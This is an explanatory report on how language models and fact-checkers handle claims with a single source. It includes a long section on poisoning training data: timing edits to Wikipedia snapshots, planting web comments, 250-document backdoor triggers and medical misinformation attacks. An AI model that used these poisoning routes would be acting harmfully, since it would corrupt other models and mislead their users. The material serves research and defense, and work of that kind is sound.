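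A model can also report that it looked for confirmation and found none. NPR asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after receiving medical treatment there. Meta AI described the claim at length and attributed it to the French magazine Le Point. In the sixth paragraph, Meta AI said it could find no confirmation from the French or Ukrainian governments, and it repeated this at the end.

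By the definition used here, Meta AI flagged the claim. But Le Point had never published the story. A video had imitated the magazine's branding, and pro-Russian websites had spread it. Meta AI identified the claim as having only one source but didn't establish whether Le Point had made it. Checking the magazine's website would have been more useful than looking for a government statement, because a government has little reason to comment on a story that no real newspaper has run.

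The position of the warning also matters. NPR did not count this answer as a debunk, and Wack doubts that a caveat helps much if it comes after several paragraphs that repeat the falsehood. A reader who stopped after the first sentence would have believed that a respected magazine had reported the story.

Caulfield recommends asking a chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again after its first answer, and finds that the second answer is usually better. In a data void, a second search will probably return the same page, so the chatbot can improve its answer only by reading that page more closely and considering which other sources should mention the subject. With bixonimania, it would have had to read as far as the thanks to the Starship Enterprise, or notice that no textbook on eye disease listed the condition.

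## False claims placed in training data through trusted sites

The papers about bixonimania, the invented eye disease, probably first reached chatbots through web search. A false claim can also enter a model's weights through its training data. Researchers call it data poisoning when someone plants material in that data to change what a model says or does.

A planted claim can reach a model more easily, and more often, through a trusted site. Developers filter web pages for quality, and *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) notes that the filters often score a page by how much it resembles Wikipedia or how educational it seems. Developers may also train on favored collections more than once, and *Small edits, large models* (2026) reports that Wikipedia gets more weight in training than ordinary crawled pages. People also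 copy from sources they trust. The compilers who reprinted "dord" and the researchers who cited the bixonimania preprints each created another document that a model could train on.

Some people try to influence models this way without spreading falsehoods. *Small edits, large models* used Wikipedia's revision histories to isolate the text that one advocacy group had added, then estimated how much the edits influenced models' predictions. Such estimates are weaker evidence than a comparison of models trained with and without the edits, but they suggest that ordinary, lasting edits can also influence a model.

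### Brief edits to Wikipedia

Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed why this doesn't fully protect language models. Developers train on a downloaded copy of the whole encyclopedia, which Wikipedia produces at regular intervals, rather than on the live site. If a false sentence is online when the copying process reaches its article, it stays in that copy even after an editor removes it from the site.

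The researchers estimated that an attacker who tried to edit every English Wikipedia article once could have placed false text in the copies of 6.5% of them. They based this on 18 months of editing records and did not change any articles. The estimate leaves out Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its power to block users, so they expected the real figure to be lower. Of the 35 other language editions they examined, 22 were more vulnerable than the English one, and the highest estimate was 25.3%. Training collections in those languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia.

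These figures measure only whether text could get into a training collection, so they apply equally to claims that other sources contradict and claims that no other source supports. They also describe how the copying process worked in 2022. Researchers at Wikimedia, the organization behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out.

The same paper described a weakness in ten image collections that consisted of lists of web addresses. Anyone who later took over one of those addresses could replace the picture. Six of the ten collections now include a digital fingerprint of each original image, so a developer can detect a replacement. This doesn't solve the problem of false claims in an encyclopedia, because a fingerprint can't show whether an article was accurate when somebody copied it.

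Wikipedia's share of training data has also shrunk. It supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model, and 1.5% of The Pile, a later collection. In Dolma 3, a recent open collection, it accounts for 0.067% of documents. The units differ, but the decline is clear. Wikipedia may still be important, because a document count ignores any repetition or extra weight during training.

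### Comments across the web

Because Wikipedia is such a small part of Dolma 3, Graf and colleagues looked at public comment sections, where anyone can add text to someone else's pages. They simulated the whole process on stored copies of web pages and posted nothing on real websites. The table shows how many pages or comments pass each stage.

| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The crawled page has a comment section | 3.4% |
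| The planted comment survives conversion of the page to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page passes simple rules on length, repetition and symbols | 28.8% |
| The page passes the checks for English | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |

An attempt to plant a comment on a randomly chosen crawled page has an estimated 0.13% chance of getting it into the finished collection. Once a comment is on a page, that chance is about 4%. Real comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for planted ones. The filters evaluate whole pages, so a false comment can pass if it is on the same page as a decent article.

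Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. The comparison is rough because the 0.13% is a share of crawled pages, whereas Wikipedia's share is of the documents left after filtering. This difference makes the comments look less important than they would be. But the 0.13% also assumes that an attacker could post on every page with a comment section. In a larger sample, only about 23% of such pages accepted comments without an account. Counting only those would lower the figure to about 0.03%, and many sites also block automated posts.

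Advertisements did not provide a way into training data. The researchers found no text ads in more than a million advertising slots on crawled pages, because the ads load separately from the page's own text. Content can therefore be widely visible to people without entering training data.

### A fixed number of documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that the success of an attack depends much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their percentage of the training data. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker needed a certain percentage, which would make large models harder to poison. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and used poisoned documents to try to make them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents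 but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest.

For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. But this result does not show that 250 documents can make a model get a known fact wrong. The trigger phrase had no meaning in the clean data, so no other document trained the model to respond to it differently. By contrast, a document that gives gold's atomic number as 78 contradicts all the documents that give 79.

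The trigger is more like an uncorroborated claim about a subject that no other document mentions. Even so, the experiments used 250 documents rather than one, and the documents were much closer together than they would be in the training of a leading model. They were about 1 billion tokens apart on average in the largest experiment, and would be 60 billion apart in a training run of 15 trillion tokens. A gap of 60 billion is below the 105 billion at which, by Chang and colleagues' lowest estimate, a model forgets a fact before its next appearance, but the model would still forget more between documents than it did in the experiment.

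Souly and colleagues did not test whether the response would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

### Known facts are harder to overturn

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) tested false claims that contradicted facts the models already knew. They continued the pretraining of four Qwen models on statements about 52 facts, such as which animal runs fastest, and varied how many of the statements were false.

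| Share of statements that were false | Answers that gave the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | more than 55% |

At every level, the models gave the false answer less often than its share of the training statements. Some of the shortfall comes from the 25 to 35% of answers that matched neither version, and the models' earlier knowledge probably contributed too. When half the statements were false, the models still gave the true answer somewhat more often than the false one.

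The experiment was also unusually favorable to the false claims, because the new training text contained only statements about these facts. In ordinary pretraining, one altered encyclopedia article about gold would be far less than 10% of the documents that give its atomic number.

An obscure fact has less protection from a false claim because fewer pages state it correctly. Suppose an encyclopedia gives the wrong opening year for a village school, a developer includes the encyclopedia four times in the training data, and two other web pages give the right year. The wrong year then makes up four of the model's six exposures. If 400 pages gave the right year instead of two, the wrong one would make up only about 1%.

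### Medical falsehoods

In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper, Alber and colleagues studied false claims about real medical subjects. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a short note from the US health research agency AHRQ, describes the study's simulated attack on The Pile, a popular training collection. According to TechSpot, the researchers chose 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, which come up more than 14 million times in The Pile. They used GPT-3.5 to write convincing medical misinformation, replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text in one of these fields with it, and trained models on the result.

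They then lowered the share of training data replaced with misinformation to 0.001%, or one token in 100,000, and more than 7% of the model's answers still contained incorrect information. The 7% figure is hard to interpret without the error rate of a model trained on the original data, which TechSpot does not give. Five standard medical tests did not distinguish the poisoned models from the clean ones.

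Most of these falsehoods presumably contradicted other medical text in The Pile. Churina and colleagues found that models usually kept the right answer when 10% of the statements were false. That doesn't necessarily conflict with the medical study's result, because Churina and colleagues asked for one particular fact, while the medical study counted any incorrect information in an answer. The poisoned models in the medical study also gave more harmful answers on medical subjects that the attack had not targeted, so the false articles may have made their medical answers less reliable in general. A higher rate of harmful answers therefore doesn't show that a model learned any particular planted claim.

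The researchers estimated that a similar attack on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 would take 40,000 articles, assuming the articles had to make up the same percentage of the training data. If the number of documents matters more than the percentage, as it did for the trigger phrase, the attack might take far fewer. No study here tests this for medical claims, which have a large literature to compete with.

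### Whether later training removes the effect

Graf and colleagues also trained models on planted comments, but tested brand preferences. The comments praised one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus. Models trained without the comments preferred the praised brand about half the time. Ordinary training text doesn't settle which brand is better, so the comments neither clearly contradicted a known fact nor clearly made a claim about an unknown subject.

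The table shows how many percentage points the comments added to the preference, before and after the researchers finetuned the models to follow instructions.

| Planted share of training tokens | 65 million parameters, before | After | 1.3 billion parameters, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 3.0 | 1.8 | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 0.01% | 9.5 | 5.5 | 18.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.1% | 18.6 | 7.4 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

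Before finetuning, the smallest dose had a much larger effect on the larger model, which also trained on more text. After finetuning, little of the effect remained. In the version most like ordinary writing, which had no question-and-answer labels, the largest model kept none of it.

In the medical study, by contrast, neither finetuning on instructions nor changing the prompts repaired the models, according to TechSpot. Wrong medical information may last longer than a preference between brands, but the different results could also come from the studies' different training data and tests. Neither study shows whether these effects would survive the much longer finetuning that commercial assistants receive.

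### Damage that a direct question misses

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) found that asking a model about a planted claim can both overstate and understate the damage. They trained eight models on 1,000 statements per country naming a false capital, such as Berlin for France. The models' pretraining had already given them evidence against these claims. After training, the models ranked the false capital above the true one in 95.8 to 100% of direct comparisons.

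The researchers then had the models use their knowledge in a game. A model said whether a country's capital was in various groups of four cities, and a fixed rule used seven of these answers to pick one of eight cities. The rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often for these models than for models trained on true statements. By the definition of absorption used here, the models had absorbed the claim much less completely than their direct answers suggested.

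Gemma-2-9B's accuracy in the game fell by 26.4 points, but it chose the false capital only 10.3 points more often, so it also made other errors. The rule can pick a third city when some answers fit the true capital and others fit the false one.

A second experiment used real Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts said that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson in New South Wales. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people over a range of fire-related offenses, and had charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. When asked for summaries and briefings, models trained on the posts mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 for models trained on corrected versions. Only seven of the 15 gave the figure of 183, so a search for that number would have missed the other eight.

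The wording of the claim also affected the models' answers. In a follow-up, models trained on passages about "arrests for arson" repeated the arrest story in more than half of their answers, even when the passages gave the correct figure of 24, while models trained on passages about charges never repeated it. A trusted reference could therefore mislead a model with a careless description, even if all its numbers were right.

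### What defenses can catch

Carlini and colleagues calculated that holding each copy of Wikipedia for a day before giving it to developers, and applying the corrections that trusted editors made in that time, would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%. Copying the articles in a random order would also help. Neither measure helps with an error that no editor notices, such as the false dictionary entry "dord", which went unnoticed for five years.

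Carlini and colleagues also suggest keeping an item only if it appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to alter many more pages. But this rule would remove every true claim that only one source had recorded, and keep a false claim that enough sites had copied. It would help with lone claims only if it also checked whether the sites were independent.

Graf and colleagues propose separating visitors' comments from the main text of a page and treating pages with open comment forms as riskier. Website owners can help by requiring accounts and moderating comments. These measures don't apply to a false statement in the main text of a respected site.

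Some developers have language models rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. In one test, 65.3% of 300 planted brand claims survived the rewriting. In another, rewriting removed about 99% of the gibberish, so it works much better against strange text than against false but fluent statements. The instruction in this test was to write "as in sentences on Wikipedia", so a surviving comment would sound more like an encyclopedia.

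Other defenses check a trained model's output. Alber and colleagues' check identifies medical terms in an answer and compares the stated relationships with a knowledge graph, a database of verified links such as which drugs treat which diseases. NYU Langone, where the researchers work, reports that it caught 91.9% of the harmful content in a simulation. That figure doesn't show how often the check rejects correct answers. The check works best against claims that contradict established knowledge. It has particular difficulty with a lone claim, because a new discovery and an invented treatment are both missing from the graph.

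An auditor could also try to trace an answer to the training document it came from. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) trained nine models on 3,537 invented Wikipedia-style articles, which gave the models uncorroborated claims with a known source. The best method put the right article among its top ten suggestions 52.2% of the time, compared with 37.3% for the best standard search method. A real training collection contains far more documents, so finding the right one would probably be much harder. But if tracing became reliable, it could show an auditor that an answer rested on only one source.

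Retraining on the truth may repair only the direct answer. In one of Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, poisoned models preferred the true capitals at least 96.4% of the time after correction, but got only 10.8% of the game's choices right, slightly worse than random guessing. Clean models that received the same extra training got 88.4% right. When the false statements had appeared alongside true ones instead of replacing them, the poisoned models got 82.7% of the game's choices right after correction, down from 88.8% before. The 10.8% result comes from three runs of a single model, so it doesn't establish a general rule, but it is a reason to test more than direct answers after a correction.

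Protecting the training data does not protect a model from what it reads later. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* says that instructions hidden in retrieved documents are often a more pressing risk than data poisoning for systems that search or act on a user's behalf.

### Prestige or breadth

When other documents contradict a claim, how widely the claim is repeated appears to matter more than how respected its source is. A respected site can help a claim get past data filters, but what the model learns then depends on its exposure to both the claim and the alternative. Slocum and colleagues found that changing only how credible the sources in their documents looked made little difference to what models absorbed. A false statement about a famous subject in one encyclopedia is therefore unlikely to change a model's answer by itself.

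A source's prestige matters more when few documents cover the subject, as with obscure local facts and many subjects in languages with little text online. In those languages, an encyclopedia may supply much of what a model learns. If no other source mentions the claim, the model has no competing answer to learn, but a few passes over one article would probably still not be enough to teach it the claim.

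A trusted site may influence models most when other sources repeat its claims. A false claim in an encyclopedia can spread to news articles, blogs and school essays, reworded enough to survive the removal of duplicates. None of the poisoning experiments measured this spread, because the researchers set the number of false documents themselves. The extra weight that leading companies give to reference works is also unknown. No study here traces a false statement from a respected page, through its copies, to a commercial model's answers.

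## How fact-checkers treat a claim with one source

Editors usually require a second, independent source to guard against errors that spread from trusted sources, but they make exceptions for facts that only one source could record. Automated fact-checkers seldom require a second source. Many label a claim "supported" if a single passage states it, and they do very badly on claims with insufficient evidence.

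### Editorial rules on single sources

Wikipedia requires multiple high-quality sources for any exceptional claim. This fits the probability rule, since a very unlikely claim can remain doubtful even after it appears in a good source. Wikipedia's *Verifiable but not false*, an essay with no official force, adds that a detailed statement in a reliable source isn't always reason enough to include a claim. Wikipedia's verifiability policy also restricts questionable sources, such as those with a poor reputation for fact-checking or a conflict of interest. A respected dictionary is not a questionable source, and "dord" does not look like an exceptional claim, so neither rule would reliably catch a ghost word.

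*The commitments of the Code of Principles*, from the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), requires fact-checking organizations to check every key element of a claim against more than one named source, unless only one source is relevant to the topic. They must also prefer primary sources and identify their evidence so that readers can repeat the check. The exception covers many true lone claims. For example, if only a parish history records when a village got its first pump, a fact-checker can rely on that history and name it. The exception would not cover dord, because any physics textbook is relevant to a physics term.

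The news agency AP requires its reports to attribute any disputable fact that its own staff did not witness, gather or confirm. The attribution belongs in the same sentence as the first mention of the fact. Readers can then see where a claim comes from, but not whether anyone else has confirmed it.

The Canadian Journalism Foundation says a newsroom may relax the second-source rule when the information is valuable enough, depending on how good the source is and what other corroboration exists. The details of the attribution then matter more. The Online News Association's *Sources* recommends that it include anything that may signal bias, such as the fact that a drug's manufacturer paid for a study of it.

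### Tracing a claim to its origin

An editor who follows these rules first finds out where the claim began, which for "dord" was a single slip of paper.

The editor then asks how that source could know. Lexicographers know that a word exists because people have used it, and the files held no example of anyone using dord. Next, the editor looks for a second source with its own way of knowing, such as a physics textbook. Finally, the editor decides whether to state the claim outright, attribute it or leave it out. The editor should leave out dord, but could include the date of the village pump with the words "according to the parish history", since the historian was in a good position to know it and there is nobody else to ask.

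When only one source covers a subject and that source is excellent, asking how it could know is the only one of these steps that can expose a mistake.

### When a claim returns to its source

In circular sourcing, a source supports its claim by citing someone who got the claim from it. In September 2002, The New York Times reported, citing unnamed US officials, that Iraq had tried to buy aluminum tubes for enriching uranium. On television the same day, Vice President Dick Cheney cited the newspaper's report while arguing that Iraq was seeking nuclear weapons. Viewers heard the claim from both the government and a respected newspaper, but the newspaper had got it from the government.

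The Ethical Journalism Network says one of the reporters appeared to accept without question dubious information about Iraqi weapons from anonymous sources, some of them in the White House. Because the sources were anonymous, readers couldn't trace the claim to a named person or office, which made the circular sourcing hard to see.

Counting sources would not have helped, since there seemed to be two. The Canadian Journalism Foundation makes a similar complaint about the internet, where "two sources" may be two blogs that assert the same thing. A language model with both the newspaper article and a transcript of the broadcast in its context would also have two documents that agree.

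### How an automated fact-checker works

An automated fact-checker first picks out statements that seem worth checking. It then searches for relevant passages, selects the best ones, and uses a language model to judge whether they support or refute each statement.

In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) followed 293 claims through the later stages, using an open model with 9 billion parameters. Each search returned up to 40 passages, and at most eight went to the model acting as judge. The judge labeled the claim supported, refuted, conflicting or "not enough information", and rated each passage. Ordinary software then checked whether the ratings justified the label. It accepted "supported" only if the judge had rated at least one passage as supporting the claim with a confidence of 0.6 or more and had reported that the evidence covered the whole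 claim.

This check catches verdicts with no evidence, but a single passage from one source can satisfy it. An automated fact-checker of this kind would probably label dord "supported" if its search returned the 1934 entry.

The tests that researchers use encourage this. Some of the 293 claims came from FEVER, a large collection of claims that people wrote and checked against Wikipedia. The correct label is whatever Wikipedia's text implies, so if Wikipedia contained a false lone claim, a system that questioned it would lose marks. Schlichtkrull (2024) points out in *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning* that studies of automated fact-checking typically assume one trustworthy source in this way.

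### Where a lone claim gets lost

A true claim with only one source can fail a fact-check because the search misses that source. Suppose a search finds any given relevant document 70% of the time, independently of the others. It will find at least one of five documents 99.8% of the time, but it will miss a lone document 30% of the time.

Accuracy also depends on the size of the collection being searched. When Pavlíček and colleagues searched small collections built around the known evidence, a single search found all the evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points when they searched full collections, including about 20 million Wikipedia passages. Methods that searched repeatedly did not recover the loss.

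The system can also fail to use evidence that the search has found. In the small collections, it wrongly answered "not enough information" for 34 claims, and the judge had complete evidence for 33 of them. The judge abstained on 15 of the 33, and the checking software overturned its verdict on the other 18.

One of these claims was that Labor Day is incapable of honoring workers' contributions. The judge had the right passage and correctly reasoned that the claim was false, but gave the verdict "supported". The software found no supporting passage and changed the label to "not enough information". A user who gets that label can't tell whether the claim has one source or none, or whether the system mishandled good evidence.

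"Not enough information" is often the best available label for a lone claim, but automated fact-checkers are poor at using it. Pavlíček and colleagues report that in one competition, no system scored above 0.1 on claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence.

Another mistake is to treat a claim as refuted because the evidence doesn't mention it. *LLMpedia* (2026), which checks encyclopedia articles written by language models, warns that a model acting as judge will do this unless its instructions rule it out. The paper's instructions allow "refuted" only when the evidence contains a statement incompatible with the claim, for example when the claim dates a company to 1850 and the evidence dates it to 1920. If the evidence doesn't mention the subject, the label must be "insufficient".

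That instruction keeps a true fact about a village pump from being rejected, but it does the same for dord, which physics textbooks would have mentioned if it were real. None of these systems checks whether a source that omits a fact would be expected to mention it.

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tested what judges do without relevant evidence by replacing the evidence for 300 claims with passages about other claims. A model with 9 billion parameters still gave a definite verdict on 43 claims, and one with 27 billion did so on 21. About three-quarters of the smaller model's definite verdicts and two-thirds of the larger one's were "refuted".

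The larger model's verdicts matched the correct label in 17 of the 21 cases, and 17 matched the verdict it gave when it had the evidence, so these were not random guesses. Since the verdicts did not come from the documents, the models may have used what they learned in training, or some of the claims may have sounded false.

### Verdicts that outlast their evidence

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, measured this problem with a method they call Fact-Ablated Evaluation. A model labels a claim and cites the sentences that justify the label. The experimenters delete those sentences and ask again, and repeat this four times. A model that relies on the evidence should soon switch to "not enough information". The measure is:

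share of accuracy kept = accuracy after the deletions / accuracy at the start

A low share is better, because it means the verdict depended on the sentences the model cited. The table shows results on FEVER for only those claims that Wikipedia clearly supports or refutes.

| Model | Accuracy at the start | Share kept after one deletion | Share kept after four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 87.2% | 45.1% | 21.8% |
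| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8% | 24.9% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 83.2% | 33.1% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1% | 56.2% | 32.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary finetuning | 96.2% | 89.3% | 89.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, finetuning with deleted evidence | 95.7% | 0.9% | 0.01% |

A model can reasonably keep some of its accuracy after one deletion, because another sentence in the same article may also settle the claim. That is less likely after four deletions, yet the original Llama model kept almost a third of its accuracy. On a set of scientific claims, it kept only about 7%. The models had probably learned many of the FEVER facts in pretraining, which would explain why they relied less on the evidence.

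Ordinary finetuning made the model more accurate, but its verdicts then hardly depended on the evidence. Its training examples always contained enough evidence for a verdict, so nothing in its training taught it to abstain. For the last row of the table, Deng and colleagues also trained the model on the same claims without the supporting sentences, with "not enough information" as the correct answer. This made its verdicts depend on the evidence, with almost no loss of accuracy. The models in the table are small or from 2024 and 2025, so leading models may behave differently.

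The better training still teaches a model that one supporting sentence is enough. It would stop the model from declaring a lone claim true after the claim's only source had disappeared, but wouldn't make it flag the claim while the source was there.

### Tests on PolitiFact claims

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the US fact-checking organization PolitiFact had already rated. The models had to choose among PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or answer "Not enough information". For each rating, the researchers calculated:

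F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is how often the model was right when it gave a particular rating, and recall is the share of claims with that rating that it identified. For example, one model was right every time it answered "Pants on Fire" but found only 64% of the claims with that rating, for an F1 of 0.78. Macro F1 is the average F1 across the six ratings.

The researchers then gave the models summaries of PolitiFact articles that resembled each claim. The macro F1 score of OpenAI's o3-mini rose from 0.27 to 0.90, according to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. The score of a version of GPT-4o with web search rose from 0.76 to 0.92.

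DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models mainly lack access to the right information, and reason well enough once they have it. The experiment is weak evidence that they reason well, because each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. When models were given six summaries per claim, the right one was included 98% of the time, so a model could score well by finding it and copying its rating. Even without the summaries, GPT-4o with web search linked to the original PolitiFact article in 46% of its answers.

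The test shows that models readily accept the judgment of one respected source. It can't show what they do when that source is wrong, because PolitiFact's verdict was also the answer key. The models also often gave a rating when the right summary was missing and they should have abstained.

### Telling a model about its sources

Schlichtkrull proposed giving models media background checks, which are closer to what a careful editor knows about a source. Each check briefly describes an outlet's owners, funding, known biases and past failures. He collected 6,709 of them from Media Bias/Fact Check, a volunteer-run website, and had models write their own. Even with web search, GPT-3.5 included only 26.1% of the facts in the human-written checks, compared with 22.7% without search.

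These incomplete checks were still useful. Schlichtkrull chose 20 questions on which two web pages disagreed, and had GPT-4 answer from one page at a time, with or without a generated background check. Each page's claim therefore appeared in the model's context without corroboration, although another web page contradicted it. Eleven researchers compared the answers and preferred the one written with a background check 165 times, the one without 26 times, and neither 29 times. They also rated the answers with background checks less misleading, at 1.57 on a five-point scale versus 2.58 for those without.

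In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test on contradicted claims. They turned fact-checked claims into yes-or-no questions and collected the top ten Google results for each. GPT-4 found documents on both sides for 611 questions, and human annotators confirmed a conflict for 287 of them. One question was whether the footballer Paul Pogba had quit the French national team over remarks by President Macron, and the BBC and an Iranian news agency gave opposite answers.

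The researchers added information about the sources at three different stages. They could discard documents from low-rated sources before ranking the passages, or include the source's rating in the ranking itself:

ranking score = relevance + 0.8 × credibility

Alternatively, they could describe the source next to each passage when the model wrote its answer. The table shows accuracy on the 611 questions when the models answered directly and the source information came from Media Bias/Fact Check.

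| Where the source information entered | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 71.4% | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| Discarding low-rated sources | 71.5% | 78.4% | 77.7% |
| Ranking the passages | 67.8% | 75.6% | 75.1% |
| Writing the answer | 73.2% | 79.2% | 79.9% |

Descriptions at the answer stage helped by only about one to two points. The paper's text reports gains of up to 10 points in F1 and 5 in accuracy. In comparisons where the model used the same answering method with and without the descriptions, accuracy rose by less than six points at best and sometimes fell. The right answer was "no" for 486 of the 611 questions, so a system that always answered "no" would be 79.5% accurate, but unlike the models, it would miss every true claim.

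Adding source credibility to the ranking made results worse, because the most credible source doesn't always have the most relevant passage. Such a ranking would be especially bad for a lone claim in an obscure source, since the claim's only passage might never reach the model.

Knowing the source's background did not make people more accurate either. Four researchers answered about half the questions correctly with or without this information. Participants in Schlichtkrull's study had found it easier to decide which source to trust when they had a background check. Background checks may make the decision easier without improving it, although both groups were very small.

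### Whether source ratings entrench prestige

Ratings and background checks could favor outlets that are already well known. *MEDIAREF* (Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum, 2026) provides some evidence of this. The researchers assembled a public collection of 21,921 documents about 200 news outlets so that others can generate background checks without paying for web searches. Using the collection raised the share of facts GPT-4o mini included from 28.3% to 29.9%. The newer GPT-5 mini improved from 24.8% to 27.8%, with slightly more errors.

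The checks were least useful for local newspapers. In a sample that the researchers graded for how informative the background checks were, 71% of the 34 local outlets received a check that scored no more than 1 out of 3. One check on *The Jackson Sun* found only that there was no public record of it failing a fact-check. Few people investigate small newspapers, so there may be little public evidence that a reliable one is reliable, even when it is the only source for what happened at a town meeting.

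Some systems also pass an outlet's reputation on to everything it publishes. In *TRACE*, Chandra, El Filali and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to score the reliability of articles from 0.1 to 1. Each training article's score started as a weighted average of three organizations' ratings of its outlet. The researchers lowered that score only when they had damaged the text themselves. For example, they halved it if they had changed the numbers. An article from an outlet rated 0.9 would therefore keep that score in training even if the outlet itself had got the story wrong.

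The ratings themselves are weakly supported. Schlichtkrull acknowledges that a background check also relies on sources that need checking, and so on without end. Much of this research depends on one website's opinion of other sources. Media Bias/Fact Check is the main standard in his study, Ge and colleagues' study and *MEDIAREF*, and it supplies 40% of the starting score in *TRACE*.

Despite these problems, source ratings are still useful for lone claims, because when nothing else confirms or contradicts a claim, the source's record is one of the few things a reader can go on. A poor website with a likelihood ratio of 2 would raise the claim in the earlier example from 10% to only about 18%, compared with 85% for the respected reference. Schlichtkrull's results fit this pattern. Background checks helped GPT-4 give readers a better understanding of a subject overall, but this advantage disappeared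 when the page came from a trustworthy source.

A source's rating does not protect against a good source's mistakes, and it can make them more believable. The 1934 dictionary would have deserved an excellent rating despite its mistaken entry for "dord". Ge and colleagues note that a source's reliability can vary by topic and over time, but even a separate rating for physics terms would not have identified one bad entry.

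None of these studies tested ratings on known mistakes by highly rated sources. Newspapers' published corrections list many such mistakes. An experimenter could give a model the original article, with or without a description of the newspaper, and ask about the detail that later proved wrong. If the description made the model more likely to accept the error, researchers could measure how often trusting a good source misleads the model and compare that with the benefit of distrusting bad sources.
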